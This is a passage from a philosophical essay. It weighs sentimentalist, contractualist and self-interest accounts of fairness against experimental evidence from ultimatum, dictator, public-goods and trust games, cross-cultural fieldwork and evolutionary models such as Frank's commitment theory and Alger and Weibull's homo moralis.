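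Clark and Fessler (2014), in *The Role of Disgust in Norms, and of Norms in Disgust Research*, defend disgust as a morally beneficial capacity. The view has some appeal because disgust at corruption or cruelty may lead people to oppose it even when it doesn't affect them. But we still need a way to distinguish the good cases from the bad ones, and we can't do that by how strong the feeling is.

One test is whether Smith's impartial spectator could go along with using force against the rites. He couldn't, because the rites injure nobody, however revolting the neighbour finds them. The neighbour will probably reply that they do injure him, by offending his god or corrupting his children. A spectator raised in the neighbour's religion might agree, because being impartial between two people doesn't remove a prejudice that nearly everyone shares.

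### Causes and reasons

Nichols's theory leads him to relativism. In a passage quoted by IEET, a technology-ethics institute, he imagines Martians who don't condemn torturing puppies because they lack the emotions that make humans condemn it. He sees no independent basis for calling human emotions right and Martian ones wrong, so he concludes that our condemnation is justified only relative to creatures who feel as we do.

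Sinclair replies that this confuses two kinds of dependence. If we had different emotions, we might well make different judgements, but it doesn't follow that those judgements would be just as good as our present ones. Most of us say hitting people is wrong because it hurts, and it would still hurt if we enjoyed watching. Emotion may lead us to make the judgement, but the reason we give for it is the pain.

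The reply protects morality from Nichols's argument but somewhat weakens sentimentalism. If the pain justifies the rule against hitting, a person who feels nothing still has that justification, and the feeling looks more like a way of noticing reasons than a source of them. A committed sentimentalist can ask why pain should count as a reason for anyone who doesn't care about it, and Scanlon would answer that it simply does.

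Smith noticed that people are uneasy about defending justice by appealing to their feelings. When a cynical young man mocks the rules of justice, we hate what he says, but we don't like to give our hatred as the reason he is wrong. So we tell him that society would collapse if everyone behaved like that. Smith asks why the hatred shouldn't be enough if injustice deserves it, but the young man can fairly ask how we know that it does.

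## What experiments show about why people act fairly

Experiments can help explain why people are fair, and the accounts make different predictions about this. But experiments can't show whether Smith's cynical young man has a good reason to be just.

If people cared only about money, they would accept any offer in the ultimatum game and give nothing in the dictator game. Binmore's theory predicts that players will start with whatever norm serves their interests in ordinary life, then gradually drop it if it doesn't do so in the laboratory. A sentimentalist expects people to give to strangers out of sympathy, even in secret, and to refuse insulting offers out of anger. Contractualists make fewer claims about psychology, but if Scanlon is right about moral motivation, people should care whether they could defend a choice to the person it affects. Gauthier's constrained maximizer has no reason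 to give anything in the dictator game, because the other player has nothing to offer in return.

### Offers and refusals

*"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) summarises the usual results of the ultimatum game with university students. The most common offer is 50% of the money, and the average is 40–45%. Responders reject offers of 20% about half the time.

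Offering half in the ultimatum game may be fair, but it also serves the proposer's self-interest. If half of responders refuse an offer of a fifth of the money, a proposer who makes that offer earns only 40% of the total on average, while one who offers half can expect to earn about 50%. The refusals are much harder to explain by self-interest, since the players are anonymous and meet only once.

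Refusals of low offers are also hard to explain by a simple dislike of inequality. In 2003 Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher ran a reduced ultimatum game with 90 people, in which the proposer chose between two options. One was always to keep 8 points and offer 2. When the alternative was an equal split, 44% of responders refused the 2 points. When the alternative was to keep all 10, only 9% refused them. The inequality of the offer was the same in both cases, so the responders must also have cared about what the proposer could have done instead, as Smith would have expected.

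Erte Xiao and Daniel Houser (2005) let some responders send the proposer a message along with their decision. Responders refused 60% of offers of a fifth or less when they couldn't send a message, but only 32% when they could. Many apparently wanted the proposer to know what they thought of him, and gave up the money only when they couldn't tell him in a message.

Large sums can also make people less willing to refuse a low offer out of anger. Henrich and colleagues thought earlier studies had largely settled worries about small stakes, because responders were still willing to refuse a fifth of $400. Steffen Andersen and colleagues (2011), in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, tested much larger sums in villages in north-east India, where the amount to divide ranged from 20 rupees to 20,000, or about 1,600 hours' pay. Their instructions pointed out to proposers that a responder who wanted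 money should accept any positive offer, which produced many low offers. At the highest stakes, only one of 24 responders refused.

A fifth of 20,000 rupees is 320 hours' pay, so it isn't surprising that people accepted it even if they felt insulted. But the result counts against the simple formula, in which a person's lowest acceptable share is the same however large the sum. It also suggests that resentment has limited power to enforce fairness when a poor person is bargaining over something he badly needs.

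### Giving when nobody can refuse

Christoph Engel's *Dictator games* (2011) combined more than 20,000 choices from 616 experimental treatments. Dictators gave away 28% on average. About 36% gave nothing, 17% gave exactly half, and 5% gave everything.

That is a lot to give away for people who care only about money. The Fehr–Schmidt formula also fits the spread poorly. It predicts that nearly everyone will give either half or nothing, but almost half of Engel's dictators gave some other amount.

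How much people give depends heavily on who is watching and on what they know about the recipient. When experimenters in the 1990s ensured that even they couldn't tell who had given what, gifts fell by about half. In a study by Iris Bohnet and Bruno Frey, dictators could see their recipients and hear a little about them. The average gift rose to 52%, and about 40% of dictators gave away more than half. A sentimentalist can explain both results, since people feel more sympathy for someone they can see. But the first result also suggests that people usually give much of what they do because the experimenter is watching.

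A picture of watching eyes probably isn't enough to make people more generous, though actually being observed may well matter. Nettle (2013) tested 118 people using the dictator game, in which one player, the dictator, decides how much money to give another. More dictators gave something when they could see a picture of eyes, but the average gift didn't rise. A 2017 pair of meta-analyses by Stefanie Northover and colleagues, covering many more experiments, found no reliable effect on either measure.

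John List (2007) varied whether dictators could take money as well as give it. Both players had $5, and the dictator had another $5 that he could share. In the ordinary version, where dictators could only give, 71% gave something. When they could also take up to $5 from the other player, only 10% gave anything, and many took the full $5. Nicholas Bardsley (2008) also found that fewer people gave when they could also take.

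If the 71% had simply wanted the other player to have more money, the chance to take some wouldn't have stopped them giving. That chance probably changed what looked decent. In the ordinary game, keeping everything is the meanest thing a dictator can do, whereas in List's version a dictator who keeps his own money and takes nothing can feel quite virtuous. But in another of his conditions, where both players had worked for their money, most dictators neither gave nor took, so people do respect something other than an equal division.

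List's experiment was fairly small, with under 200 dictators across all its conditions. Engel's meta-analysis didn't find a significant effect of allowing people to take. But FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in an online archive of replications, records a 2014 reanalysis by Le Zhang and Andreas Ortmann. They found Engel's other results robust but disagreed with how he had coded the option to take. In their analysis, the option substantially reduced giving.

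### Moral wiggle room

Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, asked whether people want a fair result or only want to avoid seeming unfair. In their experiment, one player, the dictator, chose between option A, which paid the dictator $6 and the other player $1, and option B, which paid them $5 each. When dictators could see both players' payoffs, 74% gave up a dollar to choose B.

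In another version, the dictators saw that A paid them $6 and B paid them $5, but not what the other player would get. The other player's payoffs were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped, and if they were swapped, A was better for both players. Dictators could click a button to find out, at no cost. Of 32 dictators, 14 didn't click. When the hidden payoffs were the same as in the plain version, only 38% chose B.

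These groups are small, but the finding has held up. Linh Vu and colleagues (2023) combined studies with more than 6,500 participants and found that about 40% avoided free information about how their choice would affect someone else. When people could avoid this information, the share of altruistic choices fell by nearly 16 percentage points.

Laziness might explain part of this, since clicking takes a small effort, but it can't easily explain the results of a related experiment by Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes (2006). They offered dictators who were about to divide $10 the chance to leave with $9 instead, without the other player ever learning about the game. About a third took the $9. They could have kept $10 by giving nothing, or kept $9 and given the other player $1, so neither greed nor kindness explains the choice. When the other player wouldn't have found out about the game anyway,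 hardly anyone paid to leave.

These results give some odd support to Scanlon's idea that people want to be able to justify themselves to others. These people would rather lose a dollar than disappoint someone who knew they could have shared. But the desire didn't make them fair, because they could satisfy it for less money by making sure that nobody asked for a justification.

### Anger and the prefrontal cortex

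Henrich and colleagues mention a brain-imaging study that linked refusals to activity in the insula, a region associated with disgust and other unpleasant feelings. This fits the sentimentalist account, but the brain activity doesn't show that the feeling caused the refusal. Studying patients with brain damage is a different way to test whether it did.

Michael Koenigs and Daniel Tranel (2007) studied seven people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, in the lower middle part of the front of the brain. Such patients often show little guilt, embarrassment or concern for others. The comparison groups were 14 people with brain damage elsewhere and 14 healthy people. Participants in all three groups responded to a series of offers to divide $10.

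The patients refused the most unequal offers more often than either comparison group. On a simple sentimentalist reading, they should have accepted these offers, because fairness depends on social feelings and they had lost much of theirs.

The sentimentalist can say that people with this damage lack only some of the feelings. They are often quick to anger, and an angry person with little restraint will turn down money that a calmer one would accept. This is plausible, but it separates feelings that the simple account treats as one. Refusing a bad offer seems to require resentment but not sympathy or guilt, so a high rate of refusals isn't evidence of a strong conscience.

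In 2009 Laura Moretti and colleagues found that similar patients refused more offers than usual only when the money was an abstract sum they would receive later. When the cash was in front of them, they behaved much like everyone else. Perhaps the patients refused because they had trouble valuing money they couldn't see, not because they were especially angry.

Daria Knoch and colleagues (2006) used magnetic pulses to disrupt another area, the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, in healthy people. The participants became much more willing to accept low offers, though they still called them very unfair. This suggests that feeling resentment and judging an offer unfair aren't enough to make people refuse it. Since the disrupted area is associated with self-control, people may have to restrain their self-interest to act on their resentment.

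### Fifteen small societies

Nearly all of this evidence comes from students or from people in large market economies. Henrich and colleagues ran the ultimatum game in 15 small-scale societies, including foragers, herders and farmers who clear forest by burning it. The 564 pairs played once, anonymously, usually for at least a day's wages. Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the money to nearly 60%. The table gives some of the results. The market score is the researchers' ranking of how much each society takes part in markets.

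| Society | Market score | Average offer | Offers refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Aché (Paraguay)** | 5 | 48% | 0 of 51 |
| **Orma (Kenya)** | 9.25 | 44% | 2 of 56 |
| **Au (Papua New Guinea)** | 4.75 | 43% | 8 of 30 |
| **Tsimane (Bolivia)** | 2.75 | 37% | 0 of 70 |
| **Kazakhs (Mongolia)** | 9.25 | 36% | 0 of 10 |
| **Hadza (Tanzania)** | 1.25 | 33% | 13 of 55 |
| **Machiguenga (Peru)** | 4.5 | 26% | 1 of 21 |

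The Machiguenga come closest to the textbook prediction. More than three quarters of their offers were below 30%, and responders accepted all but one. In about half the societies, responders behaved more or less as if they cared only about money. But proposers did not commonly offer the smallest possible amount in any society. Where there were enough refusals to estimate which offer would have earned proposers the most, the average proposer offered more than that amount. Fear of refusal may still explain some of the difference, since a cautious proposer will give up some money to make refusal less likely.

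The Au and their neighbours the Gnau refused offers above half about as often as offers below it. A dislike of having less than the other player can't explain why they refused the higher offers. In these societies, accepting a large gift can create an obligation, so a generous offer from a stranger may be unwelcome.

The society people lived in predicted what they did much better than their age, sex or wealth, none of which was a consistent predictor. Offers tended to be higher where people traded more and their livelihood depended more on cooperating outside the family. At Lamalera, an Indonesian island community that scores high on both measures, the average offer was 57%.

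The link with markets is a tendency with some large exceptions. The Kazakhs have the same market score as the Orma but offered less. They also offered less than the Achuar of Ecuador, who score only 2.5 and offered 43%. *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich et al., 2010) found the link again in 15 populations, and also found that people who belonged to a world religion made fairer offers. Neither study can show that trade makes people fair, since fair people may find it easier to trade.

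*Social preferences across different populations* notes that offers in the dictator game, like those in the ultimatum game, rise with market integration. Fear of refusal can't explain the rise in dictator offers, because recipients in that game can't refuse. However, the paper also notes that Engel's meta-analysis may suggest a different pattern for the dictator game.

Some critics doubt whether the games measured what the researchers intended. *Economic models are not evolutionary models* (2005) questions whether players can be anonymous in a small, close community. In a Hadza camp, unlike on a campus of 20,000 students, a player may reasonably expect people to work out what he did. Shakti Lamba and Ruth Mace found large differences between villages of a single ethnic group in India, and concluded that local conditions could account for what looked like cultural differences. Henrich, Richerson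 and colleagues (2012) replied that their own work had also found such variation and that behaviour depends on context.

A feeling that is the same in everyone can't by itself explain why the Machiguenga accept a share that the Hadza often refuse. The sentimentalist also needs local norms, such as Hume's conventions, to explain what people resent.

### Habits from repeated games

In *Economic Man—or Straw Man?*, Binmore praises Henrich and colleagues' fieldwork but thinks they have refuted a theory nobody holds, because economists assume that people choose consistently, not that they are selfish. He also thinks one-shot experiments with beginners mostly reveal habits people bring from home, where they meet the same neighbours every day.

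His best example comes from the Orma, who played a *public goods game*. Each player decides how much of his money to put in a common pot, the experimenter increases the pot, and the players share it equally. If four people play and the pot grows by half, a player who contributes 1 gets back only 0.375, so he does better by contributing nothing. The Orma contributed 58% of their money on average. When the anthropologist Jean Ensminger described the game to her local assistants, they immediately called it the *harambee* game, after the village collections that pay for things like schools. Villagers punish people who don't pay into a real harambee. Nobody could punish anyone in the experiment, but the players may have contributed out of habit.

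In his lecture on fair play, Binmore compares this kind of behaviour to a young jackdaw going through all the motions of bathing on a marble-topped table. An observer can learn a lot about how jackdaws wash by watching it, but would be wrong to conclude that washing on marble helps them.

On this view, players should become more selfish as they learn how the game works, and in public goods games they do. Students begin by contributing 40–60% of their money on average. According to Binmore, about 90% of them contribute little or nothing after playing repeatedly with new partners each time. In 2016, Maxwell Burton-Chellew and colleagues found that people contribute to a common pot even when they know the other players are computers, which don't benefit. Some early contributions are therefore probably due to confusion, not generosity.

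Experienced players also provide the best evidence against the view that people contribute only until they learn it doesn't pay. In a 1988 experiment by James Andreoni, a group's contributions declined over ten rounds. He then announced that the game would start again, and contributions jumped back up. If the players had stopped because they had learned that contributing doesn't pay, a restart shouldn't have made them forget it. They may have been willing to contribute as long as others did, and stopped because they were tired of subsidising free riders.

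Fehr and Simon Gächter (2000) let players pay to reduce one another's earnings after each round. Contributions stopped declining, and some players paid to punish free riders even in the last round, when it could no longer change anyone's behaviour towards them. Binmore answers that a few people with slightly unselfish preferences can have large effects in such games. He is probably right, but he is conceding that those people aren't acting from self-interest.

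Binmore accepts that players in the ultimatum game don't become much more selfish over repeated rounds. He explains this by pointing out that any division can be an equilibrium, since a proposer who expects the responder to refuse anything less than half does best by offering half. In one of his simulations, offers start at about $33 out of $40 and eventually fall to $10, but they hardly change for thousands of rounds, so ten rounds in a laboratory prove little. This explains well why proposers keep offering half. It is less convincing for a responder who turns down a fifth of the money, because he can see exactly how much he is losing.

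Pure self-interest doesn't fully explain how people play repeated games either. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022) analysed how people played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Learning aimed only at one's own payoff could not fully explain their behaviour when maximizing that payoff conflicted with fairness.

Binmore's broader claim about norms has better support. In an experiment he ran with colleagues at the University of Michigan, students played a bargaining game in which many divisions were equilibria. They first practised against computer programs that steered each group towards a particular outcome, then played 30 rounds against one another. The groups settled on different equilibria, and the students mostly said afterwards that their own group's outcome was fair. Two of the programs had steered groups towards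 an outcome that wasn't an equilibrium, and those groups abandoned it.

But people can act out of habit without mistaking one game for another. In Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's *Norms Make Preferences Social*, participants walked a figure across a screen with several red traffic lights. The instructions told them to wait for green, although waiting cost them money and there was no penalty for walking on. People who waited longer tended to give more in the dictator game, and they can hardly have mistaken the screen for a real road. Some people seem to follow rules because they are rules, which would help Hume's convention survive when nobody is watching the well.

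### Whether people can spot a cheat

Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan (1993) measured how well people can judge one another, which Gauthier had only speculated about. Strangers talked in groups of three for half an hour, then each played a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma in private with each of the other two and predicted what they would do. About 74% of choices were cooperative. Predictions of cooperation were right 81% of the time. Predictions of defection were right 57% of the time, compared with the 26% expected from guessing.

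So people are translucent, as Gauthier assumed. These figures imply that players recognised about 89% of cooperators, but also mistook about 60% of defectors for cooperators. If each player judges the other independently, two cooperators recognise each other about 79% of the time. In Gauthier's formula, *p* is then about 0.79 and *q* about 0.60, so *p*/*q* is about 1.3. That is too low for constraint to be advantageous with the payoffs used earlier and 74% of the population disposed to cooperate, because the ratio would have to exceed about 2.2.

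This is only a rough test, because a single choice doesn't reveal a person's disposition and different payoffs would change the threshold. Neighbours who have shared a well for 20 years also know each other far better than students do after half an hour. But it suggests that Gauthier's advice is risky among strangers and sound in villages, which is roughly where Hobbes's warning about reputation already works.

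### Imagining an agreement

Some psychologists think that people sometimes make moral judgements by working out what the parties would agree to. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin et al., 2025) describes several shortcuts that people appear to use for this. In *virtual bargaining*, a person imagines how those affected would negotiate if they could meet. In *universalization*, a person imagines what would happen if everyone felt free to do the same thing.

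Sydney Levine and colleagues tested universalization in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (2020). Participants read about a fisherman who wants to use a powerful new hook. The lake can survive a few people using it, but the fish will disappear if many do. In some versions many other people want to use the hook, and in others hardly anyone does, but nobody else actually uses it in any version. Participants were less willing to approve of the fisherman using the hook when many others wanted to use it. He does the same small amount of harm in each case, so a simple count of the consequences can't explain the difference, and a fixed rule against the hook can't explain it either.

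In later experiments on virtual bargaining, Levine and colleagues asked people about a man who could earn money by interfering with his neighbour's property but had no time to ask permission. The usual rule forbids this, but people were more willing to allow it when the neighbour's share of the money would more than cover the damage, so he would probably have agreed.

Levine and colleagues call this contractualism, using the word broadly. They describe a contract as an agreement that self-interested people join because each benefits, and suggest measuring the ideal agreement by the Nash product. This view is closer to Gauthier's than to Scanlon's. The property experiments fit either theory, since a neighbour who gains from the deal has no reason to reject it. To separate the two theories, an experiment would need a party with so little bargaining power that he would accept terms he could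 reasonably object to.

These studies also measure what people say about imaginary fishermen. Dana's dictators would probably have said that one ought to click the button.

### What the evidence rules out

The theory that people care only about money fails as a general description, because people playing anonymously refuse free money from strangers they will never meet again. The wider view that fairness usually serves a person's own interests fits the evidence much better. Binmore can explain why offers differ so much between societies and why contributions to a common pot decline, but not why some people punish in the last round or why about a tenth keep contributing however often they play.

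No experiment could show that keeping agreements is irrational, but Gauthier can't assume that people are good enough at spotting cheats to make honesty advantageous among strangers.

The experiments rule out the sentimentalist explanation that people act fairly out of a steady sympathy, one that makes them want others to do well whatever the circumstances. List's dictators lost most of their sympathy when they could take money. Resentment explains the results better, since responders care about the choice the proposer made, but the patients show that resentment can operate where guilt and sympathy are weak.

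Many people clearly dislike being unable to justify themselves to others, enough to pay a dollar to avoid it. But contractualists can't claim that people reliably act on principles they could justify to others. Someone who would never knowingly take more than half of a shared water supply may still prefer not to measure how much he has taken.

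## Whether self-interest explains the moral sentiments

Sentimentalists could be right about how morality works while something close to self-interest explains why it exists. People eat because they are hungry, but hunger exists because it kept their ancestors alive. Guilt and resentment may work in the same way. In *A mutualistic approach to morality*, Baumard, André and Sperber (2013) separate the "how" question, about the mental and social mechanisms behind moral judgement, from the "why" question, about morality's effects on *fitness*, or reproductive success.

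### Guilt and anger as commitments

The economist Robert Frank explained the moral sentiments by self-interest in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). People often benefit from binding themselves to do something they won't want to do when the time comes. *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (Collins, 2012) summarises how guilt can stop a person from cheating when a cool calculation favours it, and how anger can make him punish a cheat when he would lose more than he gained by doing so.

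*The Evolution of Morality and the Role of Commitment* (Akdeniz and van Veelen, 2021) uses a small *trust game* to show how guilt could benefit the person who feels it. The trustor has 3 euros, which she can keep or send to the trustee. If she sends them, they double to 6, and the trustee decides how much to return. If he cares only about money, he returns nothing, and since she can foresee this, she keeps her 3. But suppose he would feel so bad about keeping it all that he would return 4, and she knows it. She then sends the money and ends with 4 euros instead of 3, and he ends with 2 instead of nothing. His guilt makes him give up 4 euros, but he still gains from it because she would not have sent the money otherwise.

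Anger works similarly in the ultimatum game. With 4 euros to divide, a proposer who knows that the responder will angrily refuse anything below 2 does best to offer 2. The responder gains only at the proposer's expense, so Frank's theory can explain vengeful feelings as well as kind ones.

Kinship doesn't explain this combination nearly as well. Biologists expect a gene for helping relatives to spread if *rb* > *c*, where *c* is the helper's loss, *b* is the relative's gain, and *r* is how closely they are related. Akdeniz and van Veelen point out that this rule gives the relative's gains a fixed weight. It can't produce someone who helps another person when he has more than they do but accepts a loss to hurt them when he has less, as Fehr and Schmidt's formula requires.

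Some researchers think people are fair to strangers because our ancestors rarely met anyone only once, so they never needed to treat one-off meetings differently. Akdeniz and van Veelen object that our ancestors could easily have done better by cheating at first and cooperating only if the other person turned up again. In experiments, people also adjust their behavior quite accurately to how likely a game is to continue.

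### Why the feelings must show

A conscience that nobody can detect gains the trustee nothing, because the trustor will treat him like everyone else. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, observes that a blush may give away a lie, but being known as a blusher can be a great advantage. Gauthier's argument needed people to be translucent for the same reason, and according to *Emotions as strategic signals*, a review of Frank's theory, Frank must be endorsing a version of constrained maximization. Frank explains where the disposition comes from, which Gauthier did not. But a trustee who returns the money because keeping it would make him miserable is doing what he prefers, so it is odd to call him constrained.

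Salahshour and Couzin (2025), in *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*, modelled feelings that everybody can see. Each player gives a weight of δ to the other's payoff and 1 − δ to his own. Suppose mutual cooperation at the well were worth 4.5 to each player instead of 3, and B has a δ of 0.15. If A cooperates, B values cooperating at 4.5 and cheating at 0.85 × 5, or 4.25, so B cooperates. If A cheats, B values cooperating at 0.15 × 5, or 0.75, and cheating at 1, so B cheats. People like B can therefore cooperate with one another and withhold cooperation from the selfish.

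With the original payoff of 3, no value of δ has this effect. B would need a δ above 0.4 to cooperate with a cooperator, and anyone who cares that much would also cooperate with a cheat. So concern has to be both visible and conditional on the other person sharing it.

### The problem of mimicry

Suppose a man can look guilty without feeling guilty. In the trust game, he keeps all 6 euros he receives, while an honest trustee keeps 2 and returns 4. People like him will become more common until trustors stop sending money. If a share *m* of the people who look trustworthy are fakes, a trustor who sends her money gets back 4(1 − *m*) euros on average. This is less than the 3 euros she started with if *m* is above a quarter.

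Dishonest people don't have to fake honesty very well to profit from it. If trustors judged people as accurately as the players in Frank, Gilovich and Regan's experiment did, honest trustees would average about 1.8 euros and dishonest ones 3.6. Trusting people judged cooperative would still pay, because 81% of them really were cooperative, so trustors would average 3.24 euros (81% of 4). The accuracy figures come from a different game, but they show that people can be worth trusting on average while the dishonest among them do best.

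Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) later ran three replications, combined the results of all the known ones, and confirmed that people can predict each other's choices after a short conversation. But Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher (2005), in *Altruists with Green Beards*, found that selfish players earned more than those who cooperated conditionally, even though players predicted one another better than chance. Frank rejects their conclusion that this refutes him. However, in a reply subtitled *Still Kicking?*, Frank (2005) restates the standard that economists should add a taste such as guilt to their models only if they can plausibly show that it doesn't hamper people in competing for resources. By that standard, the selfish players' higher earnings are at least awkward for him, though a cheat in a village would have to live with his reputation afterwards.

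Frank's best defence is that guilt causes both honesty and blushing. A mutation that removed guilt would also remove the blush, and few people can blush at will. The defence works less well for a warm voice or a solemn promise, which actors and swindlers routinely fake. People who blush sincerely can also let others down. In Dana's dictator game, many of the dictators who declined to learn how their choice affected the other player may have been quite capable of guilt but avoided information that might make them feel it.

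Akdeniz and van Veelen grant that someone who only seemed committed could have an advantage, but they suggest setting the problem aside for now. They reason that people do refuse unfair offers and return money entrusted to them, so this behavior must have evolved somehow. That is a fair reason to keep looking for a solution, but it isn't evidence that the feelings evolved as commitments.

Fairness can benefit people who meet repeatedly, even if it doesn't show on their faces. McAvoy and colleagues simulated pairs who adjusted their strategies in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. When both players cared only about their own payoffs, about 6% of pairs ended up cooperating. When one player cared about the joint payoff and about keeping the two payoffs close, most pairs did, because that player's conditional cooperation made cooperating worthwhile for the selfish one. But selfish learning did better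 if players could change what they cared about as quickly as they changed their strategies, so a concern for fairness has to be fairly stable to be useful.

### Choosing partners

The neighbours at the well are stuck with each other, but people who fish or trade together can often leave. Baumard and colleagues think fairness evolved because people could choose their partners in this way. Someone who takes too much loses partners to people who take less, while someone who takes too little gives away more than they need to in order to keep a partner. Shares therefore move towards what each person could get elsewhere.

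Suppose two women who are equally good at fishing catch 12 fish a day together. Everyone else in the village splits evenly, so each woman could get 6 fish with a new partner, but finding one is as bad for her as losing 1 fish. Neither will stay for less than 5, so each ends up with between 5 and 7. The easier it is to switch partners, the closer they get to 6 each.

Now suppose one of them is much in demand and could get 8 fish elsewhere, after subtracting what she would lose by looking, while the other could get only 3. They still catch 12 together. The first will leave if she gets less than 8, and the second if she gets less than 3, so they have one fish to bargain over. The Nash solution splits that fish equally, giving them 8.5 and 3.5. An equal split of the whole catch would give the first woman only 6, so she would leave once she found someone else.

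According to *On the evolutionary origins of equity*, explanations of fairness based on empathy, spite or random drift equate it with equality, whereas competition for partners determines the proportions of an unequal split. This fills a gap in Binmore's account, which left the proportions to social indices that people learn by imitation. It also fits the common view that people who contribute more should get more. But someone may be in demand as a partner because she is skilled or because she owns the only boat, and many people would not reward her equally in these two cases, as the market does.

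The share someone could get elsewhere also depends on how everyone else divides the catch. If every older woman in the village takes 8 fish and gives her younger partner 4, a young woman gains nothing by switching to another older woman. Partner choice protects her only if some older women offer more, or if she can pair with someone her own age.

A purely self-interested person could do everything the theory has required so far, but he might have trouble finding partners if people suspect that he will stop being fair when it no longer suits him. Raihani and Barclay (2016), in *Exploring the trade-off between quality and fairness in human partner choice*, had people choose between partners who differed in wealth and fairness. They usually preferred the richer of two equally fair partners, but they preferred a poor, fair partner to a rich, stingy one, especially when wealth was liable to change.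 This makes sense if they thought the fairness would last longer than the money. Partner choice doesn't support anger at unfair offers in the same way, because a proposer who can choose will pick a responder who seldom refuses.

### Alger and Weibull's *homo moralis*

In *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2012) assume that people cannot see each other's preferences. If people also meet at random, selection favours pure self-interest. But people deal more often with relatives and others from the same place, school or religion, who are more likely to have inherited or learned the same preferences.

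Let π(*x*, *y*) be a person's payoff when she does *x* and the other does *y*. *Homo moralis* is someone with the utility function

*u*(*x*, *y*) = (1 − κ) × π(*x*, *y*) + κ × π(*x*, *x*)

The first part is her own payoff. The second is what she would get if the other person did the same, which is Alger and Weibull's version of Kant's rule to act only as you could will everyone to act. The weight κ is her degree of morality. At 0 she is purely selfish, and at 1 she does whatever would be best if everybody did it. The other person's payoff doesn't appear in the formula, so she isn't sympathetic.

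Selection favours a κ equal to σ, the *index of assortativity*. This is roughly the chance that a rare newcomer's partner is another newcomer of the same type. To see why, suppose everyone does *x* and a few newcomers do *y*. A newcomer averages

(1 − σ) × π(*y*, *x*) + σ × π(*y*, *y*)

This is the utility that a *homo moralis* with κ = σ would get from switching to *y*. If she has no reason to switch, a newcomer who does *y* can't do better than she does.

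At the well, with the original payoffs, everyone who draws half gets 3. A newcomer who cheats gets 5 from an honest neighbour and 1 from another cheat, so if σ is his chance of meeting another cheat, he averages 5 − 4σ. Cheating spreads when σ is 0.25, because he averages 4, but dies out when σ is 0.75 and he averages only 2. A neighbour with a κ of 0.75 gives that much weight to what he would get if everyone acted as he does. He therefore also values cheating an honest neighbour at 2, and will stop at half even on a single night when nobody is watching.

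When a *homo moralis* gives to someone poorer, she does so because sharing would have been good insurance before either knew who would be rich, though her motive can look like a dislike of inequality. This is close to Harsanyi's reasoning behind the veil of ignorance. In one of Alger and Weibull's examples, one person has 11 units and the other has 1, and each extra unit is worth less to a person the more he has. A *homo moralis* who has the 11 units gives away 1.4 if her κ is 0.25 and 3 if it is 0.5.

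But the two motives can also lead to different choices. Alger and Weibull cite an experiment by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin in which people chose between 400 each and a division that gave them 375 and the other person 750. About half chose the second, giving up 25 for a less equal division. A κ of around 0.15 would account for that. Since κ can be chosen to fit the result, a better test would measure how often like types meet and see whether that frequency predicts how people behave.

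The model also measures success across the whole population, but Akdeniz and van Veelen warn that people who cooperate locally often compete locally too. If I help a neighbour who shares my preferences, and his children then crowd out the children of other neighbours who share them, the preferences may not spread.

### Fitness and interest

None of these theories shows that fair people are secretly selfish. If Frank is right, guilt benefited the people who felt it because they did not stop to calculate their own advantage.

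Evolutionary explanations of the moral sentiments don't show that being fair is in a person's interest. Fitness depends on how many descendants a person leaves, and a woman who wants to spend her life painting may not care how many she has. A feeling that was useful on average in the past can also be harmful now. A reputation for revenge may have protected a man in a camp of fifty people, but a driver who chases a stranger down a motorway doesn't build a reputation among people he will meet again.

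In the title of his 1987 paper, Frank asks whether a self-interested person would want a conscience if he could choose. In the trust game he would, provided the other player could tell he had one, since he would get 2 euros instead of nothing. That is a good reason to acquire a conscience or to raise children with one. But as with Parfit's drug, it doesn't follow that he has a reason to act on his conscience once he has the money. Returning the 4 euros would spare him guilt, but that reason, like Hume's appeal to peace of mind, applies only to someone who already has a conscience.

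### The debunking argument

Some philosophers draw a more skeptical conclusion. If resentment evolved because angry people got bigger shares, our ancestors would have come to resent small shares whether or not they were unfair, so resenting a small share is no evidence that it is unfair. The philosopher Richard Joyce compares this to discovering that someone slipped you a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost at Waterloo. Napoleon did lose, but if the pill is your only reason for believing it, you should be less sure.

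The usual reply to the debunker is that a belief's origin doesn't settle whether it is justified. Our ability to count evolved too, and nobody gives up arithmetic for that reason. The debunker can answer that counting lions correctly kept people alive only because the lions were there, whereas resentment could have helped them survive even if there were no moral facts. This answer works well against someone whose only evidence for a moral belief is the feeling, but less well against someone who can give another reason, such as that hitting people hurts them.

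But Sharon Street (2006) extends the argument to reasons like that one. Animals that didn't mind pain tended to die young, so we would probably think pain mattered whatever the truth about reasons was. This is a serious problem for Scanlon, who thinks such truths don't depend on what anyone wants. Street concludes that values depend on the attitudes of those who hold them, not that nothing is valuable.

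The evolutionary argument against the moral sentiments does not help a contractarian who wants to base morality on self-interest instead. Concern for one's own future also evolved because it was advantageous, so if that origin discredits guilt, it should discredit prudence as well.

Knowing where a feeling came from can still help us decide when to rely on it. In *How Neuroscience Can Vindicate Moral Intuition*, Freiman reports psychologist Joshua Greene's advice to trust intuition in everyday dealings but to reason more critically about unfamiliar or controversial questions, especially about large institutions. Freiman thinks this partly vindicates intuition as a guide to personal conduct, though he judges it by a utilitarian standard that doesn't come from the feelings themselves.

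Partner choice suggests similar caution about the *absence* of resentment. If people resent only shares worse than they could get elsewhere, a woman whose other offers were all for 3 fish may be quite content with 3.5. Her contentment reflects what the other boats were offering and is very little evidence of whether her share is fair.

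## Tolerance: a truce between rivals or a principle

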